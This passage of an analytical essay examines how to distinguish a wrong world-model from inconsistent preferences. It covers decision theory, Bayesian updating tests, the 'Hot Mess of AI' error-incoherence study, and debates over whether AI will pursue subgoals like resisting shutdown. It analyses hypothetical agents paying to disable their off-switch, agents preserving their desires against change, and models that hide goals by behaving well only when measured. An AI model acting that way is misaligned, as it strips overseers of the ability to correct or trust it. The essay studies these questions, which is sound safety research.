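| Success is 50% likely, shutdown has a chance of 0 to 0.3, and tampering with the switch might destroy the machine | Leaves the switch alone | Pays up to 2.53 to disable it, if it gives destruction a 1% chance |
| Success has a chance of 0.4 to 0.7, failure costs a point, and shutdown has a chance of 0.1 | Pays up to 0.95 to keep the switch working | Pays up to 0.47 to disable it |

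In the first row, tampering has a worst-case value of zero, while leaving the switch alone is worth at least 1.35. In the second, the worst hypothesis is that the machine loses 0.2 points a round while it runs, so an agent that chooses by the worst case prefers that it stop. Caution about the danger of shutdown makes the agent more inclined to disable the switch, while caution about tampering, or about how well it will do if it stays on, makes it less inclined.

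Lanzani's rule can have the second effect on the original coin learner. The coin always shows the side the learner didn't guess, so an alternative in which the outcome depends on the guess fits the data perfectly. The average log-ratio is ln 2, and with *c* = 1 a guess with an even chance of success is worth 0.415 points instead of 0.5. If the learner valued every future round this way, it would give up at most 1.97 points to disable the switch, rather than 2.37. But if it broke ties in favour of heads, it would guess heads every time and be right half the time. Its best hypothesis would then fit as well as any alternative that ignores the order of the flips, so it would have no concern about misspecification and would still give up as much as 2.37 points.

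The second row of the table also depends on the machine having to attempt the task. If it could stay on and do nothing without penalty, caution might remove its reason to resist shutdown but would not give it a reason to prefer shutdown.

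## Telling a wrong model from inconsistency by watching behaviour

An observer usually can't look up an agent's hypotheses or utility function. He has to work out both its beliefs and its preferences from its choices, and perhaps from some probabilities it states. If he assumes its beliefs are true, he may take its mistakes for inconsistent preferences.

### A commuter who keeps changing his route

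A man drives to work every morning, either through a tunnel or over a bridge. The tunnel always takes 30 minutes. The bridge takes 20 minutes if it is clear and 40 if there is a jam. Jams happen on 40% of days, independently of the day before, so the bridge takes 28 minutes on average and is the better choice every morning.

The man is certain that jams tend to persist. He hears on the radio whether the bridge was jammed yesterday, and he thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be the same today.

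| Yesterday's bridge | His probability of a jam | His expected time by bridge | His choice | True average by bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.2 | 24 minutes | Bridge | 28 minutes |
| Jammed | 0.8 | 36 minutes | Tunnel | 28 minutes |

He changes route on nearly half of all mornings. Suppose an observer knows that jams are independent and assumes that the man knows it too. This observer considers the radio report irrelevant, so the man seems to face the same choice every day and to rank the routes differently. If he paid for each change of route, he would look like Omohundro's traveller. No utility function makes him strictly prefer the bridge on one morning and the tunnel on another if the probability of a jam is 0.4 on both. If the observer uses the man's own probabilities instead, the single goal of getting to work quickly explains every choice.

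The observer could find this out by asking the man on Sunday what he will do after each possible report. A coherent commuter with this wrong model will say he'll take the bridge after a clear day and the tunnel after a jam, and then do so. An inconsistent one might say he'll take the bridge whatever he hears, and then take the tunnel. *Identifying the occurrence or non occurrence of cognitive bias* (2018), which deals with situations like the Monty Hall problem, states the general principle that Bayesian decision theory gets its force from how choices before the evidence relate to choices after it. Choices after the evidence reveal much less on their own, because we can explain any one of them by assuming the agent held a suitable belief.

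### Which updating rules fit a wrong model

Psychologists and economists have described many ways people seem to depart from Bayes' rule, such as overreacting to news. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, work out which of these could equally well come from applying Bayes' rule to a wrong model.

In their setting, an agent has a prior over a finite set of states and sees a signal, and its updating rule specifies a new belief for every signal. They assume that no signal rules out any state and that the agent knows which signals are possible, although it may be wrong about how likely they are. They prove that some model reproduces the rule if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the possible new beliefs, with positive weight on each. With two states, the prior has to lie strictly between the lowest and highest new beliefs, unless no signal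 changes the agent's mind. The weighted-average condition is essentially the one that Catonini and Lanzani found for safety from sure losses.

A person who overreacts to signals passes the test. Suppose a state is equally likely to be good or bad, and a signal matches it 70% of the time. After a good signal, the correct probability of the good state is 0.7. Someone who always moves her belief one and a half times as far as she should will put it at 0.8, or at 0.2 after a bad signal. A Bayesian who thought the signal was 80% accurate would have the same beliefs.

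A wrong model can explain some cases of base-rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to the prior, but not others. Suppose a woman's prior for the good state is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. When a signal arrives, she starts from the square root of those odds, 3 to 1. If the signal is 70% accurate, she goes to 0.875 after a good signal and about 0.56 after a bad one. Both are below 0.9, so no model of the signal can explain them. If the signal is 90% accurate, she goes to about 0.96 or 0.25, which a wrong model can explain.

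The same woman would also pass with the weaker signal if her prior had been 0.75, since Bayes' rule then gives the beliefs she ends up with. So the observer has to measure her prior, for instance from bets she makes before the signal, rather than assume it equals the true base rate.

### What the agent expects to believe

Several models can produce the same updating rule. Suppose an agent's belief starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 after a bad, neutral or good signal. The agent might expect a neutral signal 20% of the time or 80% of the time, with good and bad signals equally likely in both cases. These two models lead to the same beliefs after each signal but different choices before it. If the agent wins a dollar for guessing the state correctly, it will pay up to 24 cents to see the signal under the first model and only up to 6 cents under the second.

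Bohren and Hauser therefore add the agent's forecast of its own future belief, which an observer can also elicit. They prove that one model fits both the updating rule and the forecast if and only if two conditions hold. The average of the forecast beliefs must equal the prior, and the agent must expect exactly those beliefs that it might actually reach. If each signal leads to a different belief, the probability that the agent's model gives to signal *z* in state *i* is then

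$$\hat\mu_i(z) = \frac{\hat\rho(z)\,h_i(z)}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the prior for the state, $h_i(z)$ is the agent's belief in it after the signal, and $\hat\rho(z)$ is the probability that the forecast gives to reaching that belief.

An agent's forecast may be wrong without being inconsistent. Suppose an agent's belief starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.6 after good news and 0.3 after bad news. The agent must expect good news two-thirds of the time, because that is the only forecast that makes its later beliefs average to 0.5. If good and bad news are in fact equally common, its belief falls to 0.45 on average. An observer can predict this fall, but the agent can't. If the agent also predicted the fall and still believed 0.5 today, it would be inconsistent.

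### Tests that assume the agent understands its evidence

Some statistical tests of Bayesian updating can't distinguish a wrong model from inconsistency. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* derives one such test from the observation that a Bayesian who keeps changing her mind should, on average, become correspondingly more certain. Movement is measured by the squared change in a probability π, and uncertainty by π(1 − π). The test checks whether total movement equals the total fall in uncertainty on average, as it should for a Bayesian.

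The agent who thinks a 70% accurate signal is 80% accurate fails the test, although she follows Bayes' rule. Over two signals, her average movement is about 0.139, but her uncertainty falls by only about 0.113 on average. The two quantities are equal if we average using her probabilities, but the observer averages over what actually happens. A failure therefore shows either that the agent is not Bayesian or that she is wrong about her evidence.

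Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, asked what Bayesian updating implies if we drop the assumption that the agent understands its signals. The answer in Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, is that it implies very little. The main condition is that the prior *p* contains a grain of the average belief *m* that the agent holds after the evidence:

$$p = \lambda m + (1-\lambda)q$$

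for some λ above zero and some other probability function *q*. If the agent's model is right, λ is 1 and the average later belief equals the prior. If there are finitely many states and the prior gives all of them some weight, a small enough λ always exists, so every pattern of later beliefs passes.

For example, suppose an agent's belief starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.6 or 0.9, each half the time. Its belief rises either way, so it fails Bohren and Hauser's condition. But the agent might have expected a third signal, with probability 0.4, that would have lowered its belief to 0.125. If that signal never occurs, the agent could be following Bayes' rule under a wrong model. Bohren and Hauser exclude signals that the agent expects but that never occur, while Molavi allows them.

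The condition does rule out some beliefs when a quantity has no upper limit. For example, if an engineer's prior for the height of the next flood has thin tails, like a normal distribution, her later beliefs can't on average have much thicker ones. Molavi concludes that testing for Bayesian updating may not be feasible in many settings.

This pessimistic conclusion holds only if the observer sees just the agent's prior and later beliefs. The observer could also ask the agent which signals it thinks are possible. If the agent says there are only two, and that it will move to 0.6 after one and 0.9 after the other, then its present belief of 0.5 conflicts with those plans.

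### People who change models after the evidence

People often fail even the test that allows for a wrong model. An experiment in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) elicited people's beliefs about an urn after each of two possible signals. In about half of the pairs, the prior did not lie strictly between the two beliefs. The paper notes that an earlier study by Aina and Schneider found a similar share.

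One possible cause is that people choose a model after seeing the data. Suppose a ball is equally likely to come from urn X or urn Y, and half the balls in Y are red. One story is that 90% of the balls in X are red, and another is that only 10% are. Someone who sees a red ball and then adopts the story that makes red more likely will put the probability of X at 0.64. If the ball had been blue, he would have adopted the other story and again reached 0.64. If he had kept to either story throughout, right or wrong, one colour would have raised his belief in X and the other would have lowered it. If he had given both stories equal weight, neither colour would have changed his belief about the urn.

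But the figure of one half includes small slips as well as large ones. If a person's prior is 0.5 and she answers 0.5 after one signal and 0.55 after the other, her answers count as inconsistent.

### What an observer should record

Forecasts of the next observation can rule out particular kinds of Bayesian learner, but they can't show that someone's beliefs are incoherent. According to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), Fudenberg and Lanzani have worked out when such forecasts fit Bayesian learning about a stable process with independent observations. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first flip, 2/3 after a head, and 1/2 after a tail. She then gives "heads, tails" a probability of 1/6 and "tails, heads" a probability of 1/4. A learner who thought the coin had a fixed bias would give both orders the same probability, so she doesn't think that. But she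 may coherently believe that the chance of heads depends on earlier flips. Multiplying anyone's forecasts along each sequence gives a single probability function over all sequences, so forecasts of this kind can't conflict with each other. To find a conflict, the observer has to measure the same belief in two ways.

| What the observer records | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Choices after the evidence | Usually neither failing, unless the observer knows the agent's beliefs |
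| The prior and the new belief after each possible signal | Inconsistency, if the prior is outside the range of new beliefs and the agent expects no other signals |
| The agent's forecast of its own beliefs | Inconsistency, if the forecast doesn't average to the prior |
| Plans made beforehand and later choices | Inconsistency, if the agent departs from a plan after something it had foreseen |
| Several choices among the same options, with no new evidence in between | Inconsistency, if the strict preferences form a cycle |
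| Stated probabilities and what actually happens | A wrong model, if the mismatch persists through a long record |

For the last row, the observer has to wait long enough for the learner to have learned, because a learner whose hypothesis class contains the truth will also make bad predictions early on.

### "Incoherence" as a share of error

A widely discussed study of language models uses "incoherence" in a different sense. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask the same model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error of its average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. They define

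$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)},$$

with the sums running over questions. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0, and one whose errors cancel out on average scores 1.

For multiple-choice questions, they measure error by cross-entropy, the log loss on the right answer. Let *y* put all its probability on that answer, let *f* be the model's probabilities on one attempt, and let $\bar f$ be the average of the log-probabilities over attempts, turned back into probabilities that add to one. The two parts are then

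$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}] = K(y, \bar f) + \mathbb{E}\left[K(\bar f, f)\right],$$

where *K* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as before. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. They report similar patterns when they use squared error instead.

Error-incoherence is easiest to understand for software tests, where an attempt either passes or fails. If a model passes one test with probability *q*, its error is 1 − *q*, its squared bias is (1 − *q*)², and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, which here equals *q*. A model that always fails the test scores 0, and one that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9. Over many tests, the score depends on how the failures are spread across them. A model that always passes half the tests and always fails the rest scores 0, while one that passes every test half the time scores 0.5.

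### Models, tasks and results

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which can reason at length before answering. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

| Task | What the models did | How the study measured scatter |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | 10 sets of worked examples in the prompt, 3 attempts with each |
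| SWE-bench Verified | Tried to fix 500 reported issues in software projects | 30 attempts per issue, scored test by test |
| Model-written evaluations | Answered questions about matters such as survival and accepting changes to their goals | 30 attempts per question |
| Synthetic optimizer | Small models imitated a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function | 4,096 starting points |

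The most consistent result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher. The study presents most of these effects as graphs, with few numbers in the text.

Harder questions tend to prompt longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore don't fully explain the result. But it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the scatter, because a model that happens to be unsure on one attempt might both reason longer and answer more erratically. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence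 for every model except Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size on error-incoherence was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also rose with size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3. In the synthetic task, with models of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so error-incoherence rose.

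Averaging several attempts reduces variance but leaves bias almost unchanged. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. If bias and variance had started equal, averaging 32 answers would have lowered error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.03.

The paper also reprints a small survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, published in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked these by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. The coherence group gave lower rankings to the entities that the intelligence group ranked higher. The coherence group was asked how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, which is much closer to consistency of preferences than the variance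 measure is. But the rankings are impressions, and people judging from the outside can make the same mistake as the commuter's observer.

### Comparing error-incoherence with inconsistent preferences

Error-incoherence and inconsistent preferences can come apart in both directions. The scores below use squared error.

| Agent | Counted as correct | Error-incoherence | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
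| The coin learner that is wrong on every flip | The side that comes up | 0 | Consistent |
| Omohundro's traveller, who always leaves each city for the same next one | Staying put | 0 | Cyclic |
| A delivery robot that tosses a coin between two equally fast routes | Taking the first route | 0.5 | Consistent |
| A walker who misjudges distance and stops a metre short, coming from the left or the right equally often | Stopping at the goal | 1 | Consistent |

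The coin learner and the traveller never vary their answer to the same question, so all their error is bias. The robot always delivers on time, and its score comes entirely from counting one of two equally good routes as wrong. If we scored its arrival times instead, it would make no errors and the ratio would be undefined.

The walker is completely predictable, but her stopping points average out exactly at the goal, so all her error counts as variance. Similarly, the models in the synthetic experiment always choose the most probable next step, so they have no randomness of their own, and the variance comes from the different starting points.

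A wrong model can therefore produce a score of 0 or 1. Results can also vary between runs when the agent sees different evidence in each. For example, Xu and colleagues' agent settles on flattery or honesty depending on early luck.

### Objections and replies

Critics objected online that the measure has little to do with being an incoherent reasoner. One of the researchers agreed that the word "incoherence" was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. Hägele and colleagues use "error incoherence" in their revised blog post. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the post being hastier than the paper, but defended the paper's findings.

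According to the paper's abstract, larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". Critics called this summary selective because Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, since both the survey and the synthetic task showed a clear positive relationship. He defended the weaker claim that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors less scattered, and the evidence supports that claim.

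Another objection is that the score ignores how large the errors are. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent while doing almost everything right. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the study was about the kind of errors that remain, and that AI companies train models to make fewer errors without aiming at any particular mix of bias and variance. He thought scattered errors were preferable because a model that made them would not stray from its training goal in the same direction each time. Critics also noted that good players of many games randomize on purpose, so a measure that counts all variation as noise would misdescribe them.

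The most important dispute for telling the two failings apart is about what bias means. Critics said that the small models in the synthetic task miss the target because they lack the ability to reach it, and that this isn't evidence that they are aiming at something else. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear, and observed that a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a particular way. But the distinction matters here because a wrong model, too little skill or a different goal can each make an agent miss in the same direction every time, and the bias term is the same in all three cases.

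Critics also said the paper assumes that models don't hide their goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model hiding its goal would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended, so its errors would show up as bias. That is true once the model acts on its goal. But if it behaves well whenever someone is measuring, the measurements will contain only its ordinary mistakes.

### Testing language models for consistency

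Consistency tests of language models also differ in what they can detect. Bui and colleagues (2025), cited by Hägele and colleagues, found that models fine-tuned identically except for the random seed can have the same accuracy yet disagree on 70% of individual predictions. This doesn't show that any one model is inconsistent, because two separately trained models can disagree completely while each is consistent.

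Rewording a question is a better test. Romanou and colleagues (2026), also cited in the Hot Mess paper, found that rewording a question without changing its meaning can lower accuracy by up to 12%. An agent that answers two versions of the same question differently usually has inconsistent beliefs. The exception is an agent that treats the wording as evidence, like a student who thinks examiners phrase trick questions in a certain way. If the wording carries no information, the student has a wrong model. To tell the two cases apart, one could show the agent both versions side by side and ask whether the answers should differ.

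Hägele and colleagues asked models to give a probability for each of four answers and told them that the probabilities must add to one. For every model and reasoning budget, at most 1.82% of replies were in the wrong format. This shows that the models can follow the instruction within a single reply, but not that they would give consistent probabilities if each question came in a separate conversation.

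In another of the paper's examples, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected. The researchers picked this example as one of the most variable. The model might be indifferent between the two answers, or its preference might change from one attempt to the next. Adding a small benefit to one option could help tell which. An indifferent agent should then choose that option every time, so if the answers remained split, indifference would not explain them.

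To test a language model's probability judgments directly, one would repeatedly ask for the probability of a claim in some conversations and of its negation in others. If the averages were 0.6 and 0.5, the judgments would be inconsistent whether or not the claim was true. To detect a wrong model of the world, one would check how often claims that the language model rates at 60% turn out to be true. To test its preferences, one would offer three options in pairs and look for cycles that persist over repeated attempts. These tests treat separate conversations as acts of one agent, so the prompts have to give the language model the same information each time. Otherwise, like the commuter after two different radio reports, it might have a good reason to answer differently.

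## Which arguments for lower AI risk depend on confusing the two

Several writers argue that advanced AI will be less dangerous than Omohundro and Bostrom feared. One tempting argument for this view fails because it treats a wrong model as a form of inconsistency. Most of the published arguments don't depend on this mistake, so they need separate answers.

### From a wrong model to no dangerous subgoals

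The argument that depends on the confusion goes as follows. It is a reconstruction, not any particular author's wording.

1. No real AI has the true environment in its hypothesis class.
2. An agent whose hypothesis class omits the true environment is not a coherent maximizer of expected utility.
3. We have reason to expect convergent instrumental subgoals, such as staying switched on, only in coherent maximizers.
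4. So we should not expect real AIs to have these subgoals.

The first premise is probably true of any agent that models the whole physical world, but the second is false. The coin learner's hypotheses are all wrong, but its preferences are consistent, and it will give up points to disable its switch.

A misspecified learner accepts bets that lose money on average, but this does not establish the second premise, because anyone who knows less than the bookmaker also accepts such bets. EJT makes a similar point about agents who end up with less than they could have had. If they didn't know which trades were coming, we can blame their ignorance rather than their preferences.

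The third premise is doubtful too. Omohundro's traveller has circular preferences among cities and wastes resources as a result, but he needs fuel and a working car whichever city he is heading for. He would pay for both, and he would object if someone took his keys.

The best repair drops the wrong model and starts from limited computation:

1. Every real AI has limited computing power.
2. An agent with limited computing power can't work out everything its beliefs imply, so some of its preferences will conflict.
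3. Many theorems about convergent subgoals assume an agent without such conflicts.
4. So those theorems don't prove that real AIs will have the subgoals.

This version is reasonable, but its conclusion is much weaker. It shows that some proofs don't apply, not that the behaviour is unlikely. An agent can be inconsistent about the trillionth digit of pi and still see that it will earn no points once it is switched off. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers many agents that don't choose optimally.

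Another way to repair the argument is to specify what the AI's model gets wrong. For example, an AI that is certain nobody can switch it off has no reason to resist shutdown, even if its preferences are consistent. The argument then needs evidence that real AIs make this mistake, which seems unlikely for systems trained on large amounts of human writing about computers.

### Chaos and quantum randomness

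Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that even unlimited computing power would not let an agent predict much of what people care about. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate record. As an argument about risk, this becomes:

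1. Some important systems are chaotic, perhaps including human brains.
2. Every measurement has some error, and in a chaotic system that error grows exponentially.
3. So no agent, however intelligent, can reliably predict these systems far ahead.
4. An agent has less power over a system it can't predict.
5. So even a superintelligent agent's ability to do harm has limits.

If an error starts at size ε and grows at rate λ, it reaches size Δ after a time

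$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the error doubles every day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely then extends the forecast by only about ten days.

This argument isn't about coherence, and the agent doesn't have to be misspecified. It could know the exact laws of the atmosphere and be unsure only about today's conditions. Its hypotheses would then include the truth, but the agent still couldn't forecast next month's weather.

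An article in The Conversation presents a related argument from quantum theory that intelligence can't grow without limit. Solving problems requires anticipating the future, and if the universe is random at small scales, a growing intelligence would eventually reach a point where its predictions couldn't improve. The article also raises the objection that a superintelligence might discover hidden variables, which Einstein believed determine events that look random.

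That objection is speculative. A simpler problem with the argument is that the limit could be far above human ability. Randomness also doesn't make a model false, so a learner can be uncertain without being misspecified. A physicist who gives an atom an even chance of decaying within its half-life is exactly right, though she can't say whether it will.

This kind of uncertainty doesn't remove the subgoal of staying on. Suppose we replace the alternating coin with a truly random one and give the guesser a correct model of it. The guesser still expects half a point a round, so it will still give up to 2.37 points to disable its switch.

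Readers raised further objections in the comments on a LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. One pointed out that people cope with weather partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes, and that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it. Another said that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Frequent correction also limits how far errors grow. If errors double daily, an agent that corrects course every day faces only one doubling at a time, while an agent that acts once and waits ten days faces an error about a thousand times its original size.

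Another reader objected to treating "not omniscient" as if it meant "not far above humans". He imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed. It would be vastly more capable than we are without being omniscient.

Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, because a manipulator couldn't predict their responses. They acknowledge that nobody knows how chaotic the brain as a whole is. Readers replied that people already manipulate one another successfully without precise forecasts. One reader still found the idea mildly reassuring, since a manipulator that had to keep intervening would lose its influence over someone who went on a nature retreat.

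The argument gives good support for limits on long plans that an agent can't adjust along the way, but much weaker support for limits on an agent that can keep watching and responding. Being unable to foresee what will happen might even give such an agent a reason to gather resources. For example, a farmer who can't foresee every harvest doesn't know exactly how much grain to store, and so has a reason to keep a full barn.

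### Predicting subgoals without predicting acts

A different argument starts from our own inability to predict an advanced AI:

1. Nobody can predict the actions of an agent much more intelligent than they are.
2. Resisting shutdown is an action.
3. So nobody can predict that such an agent will resist shutdown.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defends a version of the first premise. He says that people can't precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a superintelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. In his proof, he argues that if a person could predict the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

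The proof shows at most that nobody can predict every decision. For example, a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. Yampolskiy does not accept the argument's conclusion. He thinks all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. He observes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which move it would make but could predict that it would try to win.

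The argument fails because it assumes that a general kind of behaviour is as hard to predict as a particular act. Someone who can't guess a grandmaster's next move can still be confident that she won't give her queen away for nothing.

That confidence depends on the grandmaster understanding chess. If an agent has a wrong model and we don't know what it gets wrong, we may not be able to predict its subgoals. This suggests a better argument:

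1. To predict an agent's subgoals, we need to know roughly what it wants and what it believes.
2. We don't know this about future AIs.
3. So we can't confidently predict their subgoals.

This argument has some force, since a learner that believes there is no off switch won't try to disable it. But it only supports being unsure whether an AI will resist shutdown, and we may be equally unable to predict that it will cooperate.

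Some authors think unpredictability makes AI more dangerous. Yampolskiy concludes that it rules out completely safe AI. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that more intelligent agents have better models of their environment, so people with worse models will find the agents' actions harder to predict. People would then have to predict the agents' goals instead. These predictions would need to be more precise for more capable agents, because a small difference between an agent's actual goal and the intended one has larger effects when the agent is more capable.

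But a better model can also make an agent easier to predict. Once the coin learner believes a hypothesis that fits the alternating coin, anyone who knows that the coin alternates can predict the learner's guesses without knowing how the learner works.

### Whether advanced AI has to maximize expected utility

The usual argument that advanced AI will be coherent, in EJT's summary, is:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose an option that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have had.
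2. Sufficiently advanced AIs will not do this.
3. So they will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

People who give this argument often add that such AIs will seek power and resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT) denies the first premise. His main objection concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what he calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give one option a higher number or give both the same number.

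A trader might try to exploit her by offering her the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she loses a dollar. EJT proposes that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the egg when she took the album, so she refuses the egg minus a dollar. EJT shows that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

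The argument would apply equally to an agent with a perfect model. A wrong model matters only because the agent might be mistaken about the offers. Suppose the woman gives up the egg expecting the album, but the album turns out to be lost, and she can only choose between ending up with the egg and one dollar less, or the egg and two dollars less. She loses at least a dollar for nothing, but only because she was misinformed.

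Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the case for completeness succeeds if we only want to model how an AI behaves, though he doesn't argue the point in detail. Even an agent with preferential gaps can want to stay on. Suppose a machine makes paperclips and staples and can't rank more of one against more of the other. If staying on produces more of both, it prefers to stay on. A preferential gap between being on and being off would matter more, because the machine's preferences would then not require it to resist shutdown, though they wouldn't stop it from resisting either.

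Bales breaks the argument down differently:

1. An agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms will accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss.
2. Advanced AIs will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Knowing that advanced AIs act as if they maximize expected utility helps us predict what they will do.

He rejects all three premises and suggests how to repair them. He answers the first by pointing out that nobody has found an argument of this kind for continuity. The nearest is about an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. Such an agent is not guaranteed to lose, though it may seem foolish. One could still assume continuity to keep the model simple.

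Against the second premise, Bales argues that being unexploitable costs more and achieves less than it seems. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences:

| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Someone could exploit this cycle only if they knew about it and could offer the right trades. Consistent agents also lose to people who lie to them, threaten them, or understand the stock market better. An AI's developers might therefore benefit more from improving its knowledge of markets than from removing its last inconsistencies.

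An AI with circular preferences might also have a reason not to build a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to swap C for A, even though the original AI prefers C. Bales concludes that AIs will face some pressure towards consistency, especially where exploitation is a serious risk, but may not become fully consistent.

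Against the third premise, he argues that we can describe any behaviour as maximizing expected utility. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It could still be maximizing expected utility if it values a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second, and an apple at the third. To predict anything, we have to restrict the utility functions an AI might have, and Bales adds in a note that we have to restrict its probabilities too.

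Bales suggests that one might argue that an AI's probabilities will roughly fit the evidence. If we assume this of an AI with a badly misspecified model, we will make bad predictions about it. For example, a man who climbs out of a window may like climbing, or he may wrongly believe that the door is locked. To predict what he will do next, we have to find out what he believes, whether or not it is true.

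Bales refutes an argument that AI must be coherent, but he does not show that incoherent AI would be safe. A company whose board has circular preferences, for example, still raises money and tries to avoid bankruptcy. Bales notes that goals with no limits on time, place or amount, such as winning as many chess games as possible, might well make survival and resources useful. He suspects that an AI's goals may matter more than whether it fits expected utility theory.

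### Desires drawn at random

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, maximizes expected utility. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, then asks what we could predict about her if we knew nothing about her desires. He represents this ignorance by drawing the desirability of each possible world independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. His argument is roughly:

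1. Sia prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility by her own probabilities.
2. Her desires are a random draw that favours no possible world in advance.
3. So for any two options, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second.
4. So rationality alone doesn't make her likely to seek survival or resources.

He does find that when there are more options or several stages, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. For example, suppose that keeping her desires would let her pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them would commit her to a third. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best of the three, she keeps her desires two times in three.

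An agent can tend to keep more choices open without tending to survive. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play. Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

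These results don't require Sia's model to be right. Suppose she has three options and is certain where the first leads, but thinks each of the others could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability. All the outcomes are different, and how much she desires each one is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. An average of four draws varies half as much as a single draw, so it is less often the highest. Sia therefore picks the first option about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. These figures stay the same even if she is wrong to be certain about the first option.

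The argument's weakest part is its assumption of independence. It allows Sia to love a world with 1,000 paperclips, hate one with 1,001, and love one with 1,002. The goals that people give machines, such as winning games or making money, usually rate similar outcomes similarly and more success above less. Staying on often helps achieve them. Gallow also lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about, while Tarsney's random agents, which tend to choose survival, care only about the final outcome.

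Gallow concedes that an agent inclined to preserve its desires may not let people shut it down to change those desires. He doubts that this makes human extinction likely, but such an agent would still be a problem for anyone relying on the off switch.

### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, reconstructs Bostrom's argument like this:

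1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acting to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

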